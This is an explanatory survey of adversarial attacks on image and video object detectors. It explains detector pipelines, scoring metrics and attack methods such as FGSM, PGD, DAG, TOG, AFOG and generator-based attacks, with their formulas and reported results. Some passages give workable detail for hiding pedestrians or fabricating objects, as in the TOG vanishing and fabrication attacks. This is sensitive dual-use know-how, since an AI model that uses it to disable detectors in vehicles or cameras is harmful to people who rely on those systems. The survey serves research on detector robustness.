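# Adversarial attacks on object detectors in images and video

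## What a detector computes and what an adversarial input is

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box encloses something in the picture and has a class label, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Dashcams, traffic monitors, security cameras and self-driving cars run detectors on live video. An adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes the detector fail, often one that looks ordinary to a person, such as a street scene with very faint noise or a stop sign with a few stickers. Research on such inputs began with image classifiers (reviewed in *LipSSD*, 2026) and later spread to detectors.

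An object detector predicts a location and a label for each of an unknown number of objects in an image. Most detectors do this by scoring a large number of overlapping candidate boxes and discarding nearly all of them. An attacker therefore has to account for many candidate boxes at once and for the steps that filter them, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change the single label given to the whole image.

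### One frame through a detector

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that takes a frame of 300 by 300 pixels. The frame first passes through the backbone, the early layers of the network, which turn pixels into feature maps. These are grids of numbers, coarser than the image, in which each cell summarises one part of the picture. Liu and colleagues took their backbone from VGG-16, a network that other researchers had built for classification, and removed its last layers. Other designers also reuse classification networks, so detectors that differ a good deal in their later stages may have the same early layers.

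SSD then lays four or six default boxes of different shapes over each cell of six feature maps, 8,732 boxes in all. The fine maps serve small objects and the coarse maps large ones. For every default box the network outputs a score for each class, plus four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit the object better. Several default boxes usually lie over the same object, and the training rule pushes all of them towards a high score, because any default box that overlaps the true box by more than 0.5 counts as a match. (The overlap measure is intersection over union, explained below.)

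The detector then filters its boxes in two steps. It first removes boxes whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. Liu and colleagues set this threshold at 0.01 when measuring accuracy, which keeps many boxes, but the example pictures in their paper show only boxes above 0.6. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount (0.45 in SSD), and repeats this with the remaining boxes. SSD returns at most 200 boxes per image.

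Because of the threshold, an attacker can remove a pedestrian from the output by pushing the score of every box over her just below it, without driving any score to zero. Lowering only the highest-scoring box isn't enough, because in NMS that box then no longer deletes its neighbours, and the one with the next-highest score takes its place.

### Two stages, one stage, and no duplicates

SSD is a one-stage detector, which goes from feature maps to labelled boxes in a single pass. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses two stages. In the first, a small network slides over the backbone's feature map and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes, called anchors, only on whether they contain an object of any kind. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. NMS at an overlap threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals. In the standard test set-up, the 300 highest-scoring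 proposals go to the second stage, which assigns each one a class and adjusts its coordinates. Both stages use the same feature maps, so a change to the image that disturbs those maps affects both.

The other well-known one-stage design is YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015). It divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes, giving only 98 candidates. The paper defines a box's confidence as the probability that it contains an object, multiplied by its expected overlap with the true box. At test time, YOLO multiplies this confidence by the class probability to get the score. An attack can therefore lower the score by reducing the object probability, the expected overlap or the class probability.

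Researchers dropped the proposal stage to make detectors faster. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, Liu and colleagues listed Faster R-CNN at 7 frames per second, YOLO at 45 and SSD at 59. In their paper on *Albireo*, a system for running detectors on video with less energy, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) write that later YOLO models remain common on small devices for much the same reason.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses neither anchors nor NMS. DETR passes the backbone's features through a transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, and fills a fixed number of output slots. The number is 100 for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). A COCO image holds about seven objects on average,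 so most slots are labelled "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch, and the loss penalises every other slot that predicts an object. The network therefore learns to avoid duplicates and doesn't need NMS to remove them.

Recent YOLO versions can also work without NMS. Taherin and colleagues ran one of them, YOLO26x, alongside RF-DETR, a descendant of DETR. An attack that relies on disrupting NMS cannot work on a detector that doesn't use it, but an attack on the scores still can. This matters when interpreting the older cases, because nearly all of their targets used NMS.

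### Video

The simplest way to handle video is to run the detector on every frame, with no memory from one frame to the next, but this uses a lot of power. With YOLO26x running on every frame, Taherin and colleagues measured a draw of 70 watts on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for vehicles and robots. The graphics processor used 34 of those watts.

Neighbouring frames look much alike, so engineers often run the full network only on selected key frames and reuse the results for the frames between. In *Deep Feature Flow for Video Recognition*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) reused feature maps. They ran the backbone on, for example, one frame in ten, and for the other nine they estimated how far each point had moved and shifted the key frame's features to match. They reported speeds up to ten times higher for a loss of a few percent in accuracy. *Analytical and Convolutional Neural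 Network-Based Motion-Vector Propagation for Efficient Video Object Detection* (2026) moves the finished boxes instead of the features.

The accuracy lost by skipping frames depends on which frames are skipped. On 200 dashcam clips, Taherin and colleagues found that skipping every second frame on a fixed schedule lowered average precision by 8.6 percentage points, and skipping four frames in five lowered it by 28.8. Their system, Albireo, predicts each object's motion and runs the detector when the prediction becomes too uncertain. It stayed within 1.2 points of frame-by-frame detection and saved 12 to 18 percent of the energy.

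Against frame-by-frame detection, a failure on one frame of a 30-frames-per-second video lasts a thirtieth of a second, so the attack has to succeed repeatedly. With key frames, a single success can last longer because the error carries over until the next key frame. Albireo complicates this by filling in a predicted box when the detector briefly loses an object it had recently found with high confidence. Taherin and colleagues designed that rule for ordinary flicker and tested it on unaltered footage, so how well it would handle misses caused by an attacker is an open question.

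### How researchers score a detector

To decide whether a box is right, researchers compare it with a box that a person drew. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a predicted box and the true box are both 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 50, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000. Their IoU is 1/3, which counts as a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5, even though half of the object lies inside the predicted box. The boxes still match if the shift is at most 33 pixels. An attack can therefore count as successful without hiding any object from the detector, if it shifts the predicted boxes far enough.

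Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's output boxes for one class in a single number. Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Adding the boxes one at a time, from highest confidence to lowest, traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) uses this definition with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes. It ranges from 0 to 1, though many papers report it as a percentage.

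Suppose a test image has two cars, and the detector returns a correct box at confidence 0.9, a wrong one at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.6. Precision is 1 when recall reaches ½ and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83. If an attacker hides the second car from the detector, recall stops at ½ and AP drops to 0.5. If an attacker instead leaves both correct boxes in place and adds a false box at confidence 0.95, precision is ½ at both recall levels and AP is again 0.5.

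A fall in mAP does not show how the detector failed. *LipSSD* lists four ways an attack can cause failure. It can suppress correct boxes, create false ones, change labels, or make the detector take longer. The paper calls the first three vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks, names it credits to Chow and colleagues. Vanishing is the main concern for a car approaching a pedestrian, but if a paper reports only mAP, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from vanishing.

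The IoU threshold also has a large effect on the score. COCO's main score averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes. The larger version of SSD scored 46.5 percent on COCO at a threshold of 0.5 but 26.8 percent on the averaged score. Comparisons of a detector's scores before and after an attack therefore need to use the same scoring rule for both.

Physical trials often lack a hand-drawn box for each frame, so AP cannot be calculated. The drone study, which attacked detectors that process radio signals as images, switched to a missed detection rate for its physical trials. Such rates are easier to collect, but they do not measure false boxes.

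### The adversarial example as an optimisation problem

Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). They looked for the smallest change to an image $x$ that makes a classifier $C$ output a label $t$ of the attacker's choice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives their problem as:

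$$\min_{x'} \; \|x - x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = t, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $m$ the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The condition on the label makes this hard to solve directly, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced that condition with a penalty, minimising $c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2$ plus the model's loss for the label $t$. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, they then searched for the constant $c$ that gave the smallest successful change. The method found images that people could not tell from the originals, but its general-purpose solver, L-BFGS, was slow.

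A great deal of later work turns the problem round. It fixes how much the attacker may change and asks for the most damage within that limit. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct answer and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change added to the pixels. $L$ is the loss, the number that training tries to make small; it is large when the output is wrong. If the model gets $x + \delta$ wrong, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example.

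The set $S$ contains the changes the attacker may make. The usual choice lets every pixel value change by at most some small $\varepsilon$, so the picture looks the same. Another choice allows any change inside one region and none elsewhere. This gives a visible patch that the attacker can print. The attacker can also require a single $\delta$ to work on many images, which is called a universal perturbation. Whether a person would notice the attack depends on $S$, so an adversarial change is not necessarily invisible.

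For a detector, $y$ is a list of boxes and $L$ adds up errors over many candidates. SSD's training loss, for example, combines a term for wrong classes with a term for badly placed boxes. An attacker who maximises the whole sum causes a mixture of failures and has little control over which ones occur. To cause one particular failure, an attacker minimises a different loss, such as the sum of the "person" scores of every box over a pedestrian. Both attacks usually compute gradients from the scores before the threshold and NMS, because keeping or deleting a box is an abrupt step that gives no gradient to follow.

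### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow solver with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This requires one backward pass through the network, as in a training step, but FGSM changes the image instead of the weights.

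Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude step works using a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. For example, a patch of 100 by 100 grey pixels has 10,000 weights, each of which might be either +0.01 or −0.01, and the weighted sum might be 0.5. This sum is a logit, a raw score that the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability, here 0.62. The attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight. On a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, that is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Each pixel's change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes lower it, so the score falls by 1.0. The logit goes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.38. If this probability were the confidence of a box and the threshold were 0.5, the detector would discard the box.

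Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score is about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's. A model can therefore tolerate a camera's own noise but fail under a deliberate change of the same size. The gap grows with resolution because the attacker's shift, $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ pixels with average weight size $m$, is proportional to the number of pixels, while the typical shift from random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

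Against a linear model, no perturbation within the limit does more harm than the one FGSM produces. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits. In an example they showed for GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel altered the label.

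Real networks are not linear, so the linear explanation of FGSM may be weak even though the attack works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around an input, and concluded that it was false. The path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many separate linear pieces, more than paths in random directions tended to cross. The arithmetic of the example still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

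### Many small steps

If the gradient changes along the way, it makes sense to recalculate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step, computes a new gradient at the new point, and steps again:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest image that the rules allow, which in the usual case means trimming any pixel that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 and $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pixel can reach its limit in three steps. If its gradient changes sign after the second, it turns back, a correction that FGSM has no chance to make. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

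Mądry and colleagues tested how well projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack they credit to earlier work, maximizes a network's loss. A deep network's loss has many local maxima, and a search from one starting point could easily stop at a poor one. They therefore ran the attack from 100,000 random points in the permitted set for each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They did not rule out rare, much higher maxima, and their experiments used classifiers on small images, so applying the conjecture to detectors is an extrapolation.

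### Ways to run the search

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every image. This tends to do the most damage per image, but on video the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for every frame. An attacker can instead train a generator once. This is a second network that turns any image into an adversarial one in a single forward pass.

A third option uses no gradient of the target. The attacker alters the image, checks the detector's output, keeps the alterations that helped, and tries again. *Out-of-the-box* (2025), a paper on black-box attacks on detectors, cites the "parallel rectangle flip attack" by Liang and colleagues as an example. Such trial and error can take a great many queries because each one gives far less information than a gradient does.

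How an attacker can search for an adversarial input depends on their access to the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack can use at most the model's outputs.

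## Dense Adversary Generation: a gradient search against every candidate box (2017)

The second stage of Faster R-CNN classifies each proposal in an image separately. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) used this fact to extend gradient attacks from classifiers to detectors. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), searches for one perturbation that causes every proposal to be misclassified. It also works on semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, by attacking pixels instead of proposals. Xie and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of adversarial examples for either task on a large dataset.

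### The search

The attacker starts with $N$ candidate boxes $t_1, \dots, t_N$ and their correct labels $l_n$, and picks a wrong label $l'_n$ for each box. Xie and colleagues shuffled the list of classes once per image, so in one picture every dog might get the target "train" and every person the target "chair". For PASCAL VOC the list has 21 entries, including "background" (no object), so each shuffle also pairs one class with "background".

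The loss adds up the gap between the two scores over the boxes:

$$L = \sum_{n} \big[ f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \big]$$

Here $f_c(x, t_n)$ is the logit for class $c$ on box $t_n$. Minimising $L$ pushes the true label down and the wrong label up.

At each iteration the attacker runs the network on the current image and keeps in the sum only the "active" boxes, the ones that the network still labels correctly. The image then moves along the gradient for those boxes:

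$$r = \sum_{n \text{ active}} \big[ \nabla_x f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) - \nabla_x f_{l_n}(x, t_n) \big], \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{0.5}{\|r\|_\infty}\, r$$

Here $\|r\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest entry in $r$. Dividing by it makes the pixel value with the steepest gradient move by half a level on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and every other value move proportionally less, whereas FGSM and PGD move every pixel by the same amount. The search stops when no active box is left, or after 150 iterations. DAG has no fixed limit $\varepsilon$ on the total change, so the perturbation stays small only because the steps are small and the search usually stops early.

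In an invented example, an image has three pixels and two boxes. Box A contains a dog, and its logits are 3.0 for "dog" and 1.0 for its target, "train". Box B contains a person, and its logits are 1.5 for "person" and 1.3 for its target, "chair". The gaps are 2.0 and 0.2, so $L$ is 2.2. Raising the first, second or third pixel by one level would close A's gap by 0.8, −0.4 or 0, and B's gap by 0.2, 0.6 or −0.4, where a minus sign means that the gap widens. Adding the two boxes' values for each pixel gives $r = (1.0,\ 0.2,\ -0.4)$. Scaling $r$ so that its largest entry is 0.5 gives pixel changes of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2.

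A's gap shrinks by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.36, to 1.64. B's gap shrinks by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24, to −0.04. The network now labels box B "chair", and B drops out of the sum.

If the gradients stay the same, the next step follows box A alone and moves the pixels by +0.5, −0.25 and 0. A's gap falls to 1.14. But the second pixel now moves in the opposite direction, which raises B's gap by 0.05, to +0.01, and the network labels box B "person" again. The attacker therefore has to check every box at each iteration, including those already misclassified.

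### Why the candidate boxes must be dense

DAG only guarantees errors on a list of boxes that the attacker draws up from the clean image. When Faster R-CNN receives the altered image, its first stage proposes new boxes, and one that is a few pixels away from an old box may still get the right label.

Xie and colleagues dealt with this by raising the overlap threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 in the NMS step that thins out the proposals. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. At a threshold of 0.70, two 100-by-100-pixel boxes side by side both survive only if one is shifted at least about 18 pixels from the other. At 0.90, a shift of 5 or 6 pixels is enough. Any box that the detector proposes later is then likely to be close to one that the attack has already made it misclassify.

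The attacker doesn't need all 3,000 proposals. Xie and colleagues kept a proposal only if it overlapped a real object by more than 0.1 and gave that object's class a confidence above 0.1. They tried several NMS thresholds and found that denser sets of proposals produced stronger attacks but took more iterations. They describe their argument that errors spread to neighbouring boxes as a heuristic, and they support it with this trend.

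### Results and costs

Xie and colleagues attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. The versions combined two backbones, VGG-16 and the smaller ZFNet, with two training sets. With VGG-16 and the smaller training set, mAP fell from 69.14 to 5.92 percent. Across all four versions, mAP was between 58.70 and 72.07 percent before the attack and between 1.95 and 5.92 percent after it.

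As a control, the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. The VGG-16 detector then scored 68.68 percent, less than half a point below its clean score, so the damage from the original perturbations came from their pattern and not from the amount of noise. The perturbations were also faint, with a root-mean-square change across an image of less than one level out of 255 for every detector.

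The search took an average of 47 iterations with ZFNet and 41 with VGG-16, and it failed to finish within 150 iterations on fewer than 1 percent of images. Xie and colleagues concluded that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks because they have many more possible targets. Their averages only partly support this, since the segmentation network built on VGG-16 took 54 iterations, more than the detector with the same backbone.

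DAG is a white-box attack, because every iteration needs a gradient through the target network. Perturbations built on one detector still transferred to another with the same architecture but different training data. Those built on the ZFNet detector cut mean average precision from 61.07 to 22.15 percent on a ZFNet detector trained on more data, but only from 69.14 to 66.01 percent on the VGG-16 detector.

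DAG is also slow. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran it on a consumer graphics card and measured 7.99 seconds per image, against 0.14 seconds for ordinary detection. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers about 240 frames in that time. A trained generator called Unified and Efficient Adversary took 0.17 seconds in the same comparison. An attacker could therefore use DAG as published to alter stored images, but not a live feed without much faster hardware or a shorter search.

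### Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling

DAG gives the attacker little control over which mistake the detector makes. A person in the altered image may be labeled a chair, or may disappear if the new label is "background" or if no class scores above the threshold. Chow and colleagues also point out that DAG depends on a proposal network, which YOLO and SSD don't have. Their family of attacks, Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), works on one-stage and two-stage detectors and lets the attacker choose the outcome.

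TOG starts from the loss that trains the detector, which has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{bbox}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

In a one-stage detector such as YOLOv3, $L_{\text{obj}}$ penalises wrong estimates of whether a candidate box contains any object, $L_{\text{bbox}}$ penalises badly placed boxes and $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong labels. The search runs PGD for 10 iterations and changes no pixel value by more than 0.031, or eight levels out of 255. The attacker controls the outcome by choosing which part of the loss to use and which list of objects to treat as the ground truth.

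For an object-vanishing attack, the attacker presents an empty list, $\varnothing$, and minimises the objectness loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big( x^t - \alpha \, \text{sign}\big( \nabla_x L_{\text{obj}}(x^t, \varnothing) \big) \Big)$$

If that loss is the usual cross-entropy, a candidate box with objectness $p$ contributes $-\log(1-p)$ when it should contain no object. A box at 0.9 contributes 2.30 and a box at 0.1 contributes 0.11, so minimising the sum drives objectness down everywhere. YOLO multiplies objectness into each box's score, so a low value removes the box whatever its label.

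Fabrication uses the same loss and the same empty list, with the minus sign changed to a plus. This changes the image to raise objectness, so the detector outputs boxes where there are no objects.

To cause mislabelling, the attacker takes the detector's output on the clean image, replaces the labels and minimises the full loss against this altered list. The list keeps the box positions that the detector predicted, so $L_{\text{obj}}$ and $L_{\text{bbox}}$ mainly hold the boxes in place while $L_{\text{class}}$ changes the labels. In one demonstration, Chow and colleagues made a detector label stop signs as umbrellas while it still labelled a nearby person and car correctly.

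There is also an untargeted version, which maximises the whole loss against the true list. Its effects vary from picture to picture. Among four examples on Faster R-CNN, it erased two cats from one image and produced false boxes in the other three. (Attacks on NMS, which aim mostly at processing time, are a separate group.)

The table gives the mAP, in percent, that Chow and colleagues measured on PASCAL VOC. For mislabelling, the target was the label to which the detector gave the lowest probability.

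| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53 backbone) | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 2.80 |
| SSD, 300-pixel input | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 1.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 1.44 |

YOLOv3 has almost the same mAP under vanishing and fabrication attacks, although vanishing removes detections and fabrication adds many false ones. Chow and colleagues therefore also counted boxes. Vanishing lowered the count at every confidence threshold they tried, fabrication raised it, and mislabelling barely changed it. SSD resisted vanishing somewhat better than the other two detectors, perhaps partly because it has no separate objectness output, only a "background" class that competes with the other classes.

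Chow and colleagues also defined a success rate for each outcome, and some are stricter than others. The vanishing rate is the share of previously detected objects that no box covers any more. The fabrication rate is the share of images in which the detector returns at least one more box than before. The mislabelling rate counts an object only if a box in the right place has the chosen label. When that label was the least likely one, the attack succeeded on fewer than 80 percent of objects, though nearly all objects got some wrong label.

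Against Faster R-CNN, untargeted TOG reduced mAP to 2.64 percent in 1.68 seconds per image, while DAG reduced it to 3.56 percent in 7.99 seconds. TOG is faster partly because it takes larger steps, which also make its changes to the image easier to see. It altered about 98 percent of pixels, while DAG altered about half. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.862 for TOG and 0.999 for DAG.

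### Transformer detectors

Perturbations carried over from convolutional detectors worked poorly against DETR and its descendants. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient (AFOG), an attack that doesn't rely on proposals, anchors or NMS.

AFOG splits the perturbation into two arrays of numbers, a perturbation map $P$ and an attention map $A$, and multiplies them entry by entry:

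$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi\big( x + A \odot P \big)$$

$P$ starts as random noise and $A$ as all ones. The loss measures how far the boxes and labels have moved from the detector's output on the clean image, so the attacker needs no hand-drawn labels. After each pass through the detector, the attacker updates $P$ by the sign of its gradient, as in PGD, and $A$ by a normalised gradient, which preserves differences in gradient size between pixels. Over the iterations, $A$ grows where changes disrupt the detector's output most. The attack learns this attention map itself and doesn't use the transformer's attention, so AFOG also runs on convolutional detectors.

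Yahn and colleagues tested twelve transformer detectors on 5,000 COCO images, using 10 iterations and the same limit of 0.031 as TOG. DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP, and a detector with a Swin-L backbone fell from 56.8 to 7.3. DETA, the most accurate of the twelve, fell from 62.9 to 25.6. A vanishing version, which presents an empty list as TOG does, did more damage to eleven of the twelve detectors and reduced DETA to 3.7 mAP.

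AFOG and TOG performed similarly on convolutional detectors. AFOG reduced SSD to 0.50 percent, compared with 0.86 percent for TOG, and was slightly stronger on Faster R-CNN. TOG was stronger on YOLOv3, reducing it to 0.56 percent, compared with 2.28 percent for AFOG in the results table (2.62 in the text).

Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG without its attention map and found that the map improved the result by 15.1 percent on average and by 30.6 percent at most, on a detector called InternImage. These are relative figures. AFOG lowered InternImage's mAP from 56.9 to 7.3, so ordinary gradient steps without the map must have lowered it to roughly 10, which is most of the drop.

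In the same paper's comparison, DAG leaves DETR at 28.6 mAP. AFOG's large lead over DAG there reflects its access to DETR's weights as well as the quality of the method. AFOG used DETR's own gradients, whereas the DAG perturbations were generated on a different detector and then transferred to DETR.

AFOG most often failed on the main subject of a picture, such as a person in the foreground. In the failures that Yahn and colleagues examined, the attention map had concentrated on other parts of the image. AFOG's running time also remains a constraint. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, ten iterations took 1.45 seconds against DETR and 54 seconds against EVA, a detector with over a billion parameters.

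Yahn and colleagues noticed that the transformer's attention lost its structure when DETR was attacked. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) made this disruption the goal of the attack. In DETR's encoder, each cell of the feature map gives a weight to every other cell, and these weights determine which parts of the picture the cell draws on. The attacker takes the cells inside detected objects and runs PGD until the raw scores behind their weights match a chosen target. In the simplest version, all the scores are equal, so a cell on a dog draws as much on the sky as on the rest of the dog. The loss contains no term for boxes or labels.

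With the same limit and number of iterations as AFOG, this left DETR at 0.97 mAP, while random noise of the same strength left it at 39.9. The advantage over AFOG was much smaller on some other detectors. With equal scores as the target, Jayasundara and colleagues measured 11.56 on EVA, compared with 12.2 for AFOG, and 3.98 on a ConvNeXt detector, compared with 3.9 for AFOG. Attacking the attention layers directly is therefore effective, but it doesn't always beat attacking the final output.

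### Predicting which images are hard to attack

All these attacks need many more iterations on some images than on others, and an attacker normally has to run the attack to find out which images are harder. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) tried to predict from the clean image alone how much effort it would take to hide a person from the detector.

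Their estimate, Quad-CLEVER, begins with the margin $g = \log s - \log \tau$, where $s$ is the confidence score of the box over a person and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. The person disappears when $g$ reaches zero. If the attacker moves the image a distance $d$ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, then approximately

$$g(d) \approx g_0 - b\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\, d^2$$

where $g_0$ is the margin on the clean image, $b$ is the steepness of the slope and $\kappa$ its curvature. Quad-CLEVER is the smallest $d$ at which this expression is zero. Take a score of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.25, which give a margin of 1.16. With a slope of 2 and no curvature, the distance is 0.58. With a curvature of 1 the slope flattens along the way and the distance grows to 0.71. Computing $b$ and $\kappa$ takes one gradient and one further calculation of similar kind, a Hessian-vector product.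 For an image with several people, the estimate is the smallest distance among them.

Xu and colleagues tested this on YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector, which they fine-tuned separately on two datasets: BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and EventPed, a harder set of pedestrian images that includes night scenes and partly hidden people. They ran PGD and the vanishing version of TOG for up to 500 iterations and recorded when each attack first succeeded. The rank correlation (1 if two rankings agree perfectly) between the estimate and the number of iterations PGD needed was 0.975 on BDD100K and about 0.92 on EventPed. For TOG, it was about 0.61 and 0.70.

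PGD lowers a person's score by following the gradient, and the estimate predicts where that path will cross the threshold, so the near-perfect correlation for PGD is less surprising than it looks. TOG is a harder test because it lowers objectness across many boxes at once. Its correlations are lower but still support the claim that some images are harder to attack than others under both methods. However, both methods are gradient searches, and they were tested on the same detector.

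Xu and colleagues used the forecast to allocate computing time, giving more iterations to the images that they predicted to be hard. On BDD100K, this let PGD reach the same success rate with 11.42 fewer iterations per image, and TOG with 2.36 fewer. With the same average amount of computation, PGD's success rate was 3.08 percentage points higher than with a fixed number of iterations. On EventPed the gains were small, and in one comparison PGD did 0.41 points worse than with a fixed number.

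In these tests, an image counted as a success if the attack made the detector stop detecting at least one person, so four of the five pedestrians in a street scene could still be detected. The estimate also requires the detector's weights, as DAG did in 2017, so an attacker who sees only the output boxes cannot compute it for the target detector.

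## Unified and Efficient Adversary: a network trained to attack a detector (2018–2019)

DAG takes dozens of gradient steps for every image and starts over for each new one. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) instead trained a generator to attack each image in a single forward pass. They wanted this attack, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), to be fast enough for video and to fool both one-stage and two-stage detectors. UEA takes one part of its loss from DAG and its training method from attacks on image classifiers.

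### Generators that attack classifiers

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g$ that turns an image into an altered copy. The copy goes into a classifier $f$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ \beta\, L_2\big(g(x_i),\, x_i\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x_i)),\, r_i\big) \Big]$$

where $L_2$ measures the distance between two lists of numbers. The first term keeps the copy close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's output towards $r_i$, a list of class probabilities with the attacker's chosen class on top. To build $r_i$, Baluja and Fischer took the classifier's output on the original image, set the chosen class to 1.5 times the highest probability, and rescaled the list to add up to 1.

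Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the attacker wants "7". The entry for "7" rises to 0.9, and after rescaling the probabilities are 0.50 for "7", 0.33 for "3" and 0.17 for "8". The other classes keep their order, which lets the generator succeed with a smaller change to the image.

The classifier's weights stay frozen while $g$ trains, and the attacker needs only the classifier's outputs and gradients, not hand-made labels. The weight $\beta$ balances the two aims. When Baluja and Fischer lowered it from 0.010 to 0.001, the success rate of one of their networks rose from 69.1 to 95.9 percent, but the altered digits looked less like the originals.

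The generators transferred poorly to other classifiers. One fooled its own target on 82.5 percent of digits but fooled a classifier with the same architecture and different starting weights on only 15.7 percent. Training a generator against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on the two classifiers left out of that training, from 15.7 to 34.7 percent on one and from 28.9 to 64.1 percent on the other.

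Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network, a discriminator. Their method, AdvGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between those two networks, and most GANs have nothing to do with attacks.) AdvGAN's generator outputs a perturbation. The generator's loss has one term that rewards fooling the classifier, another that rewards fooling the discriminator, and a "hinge" term that penalises the perturbation only if it exceeds a chosen size.

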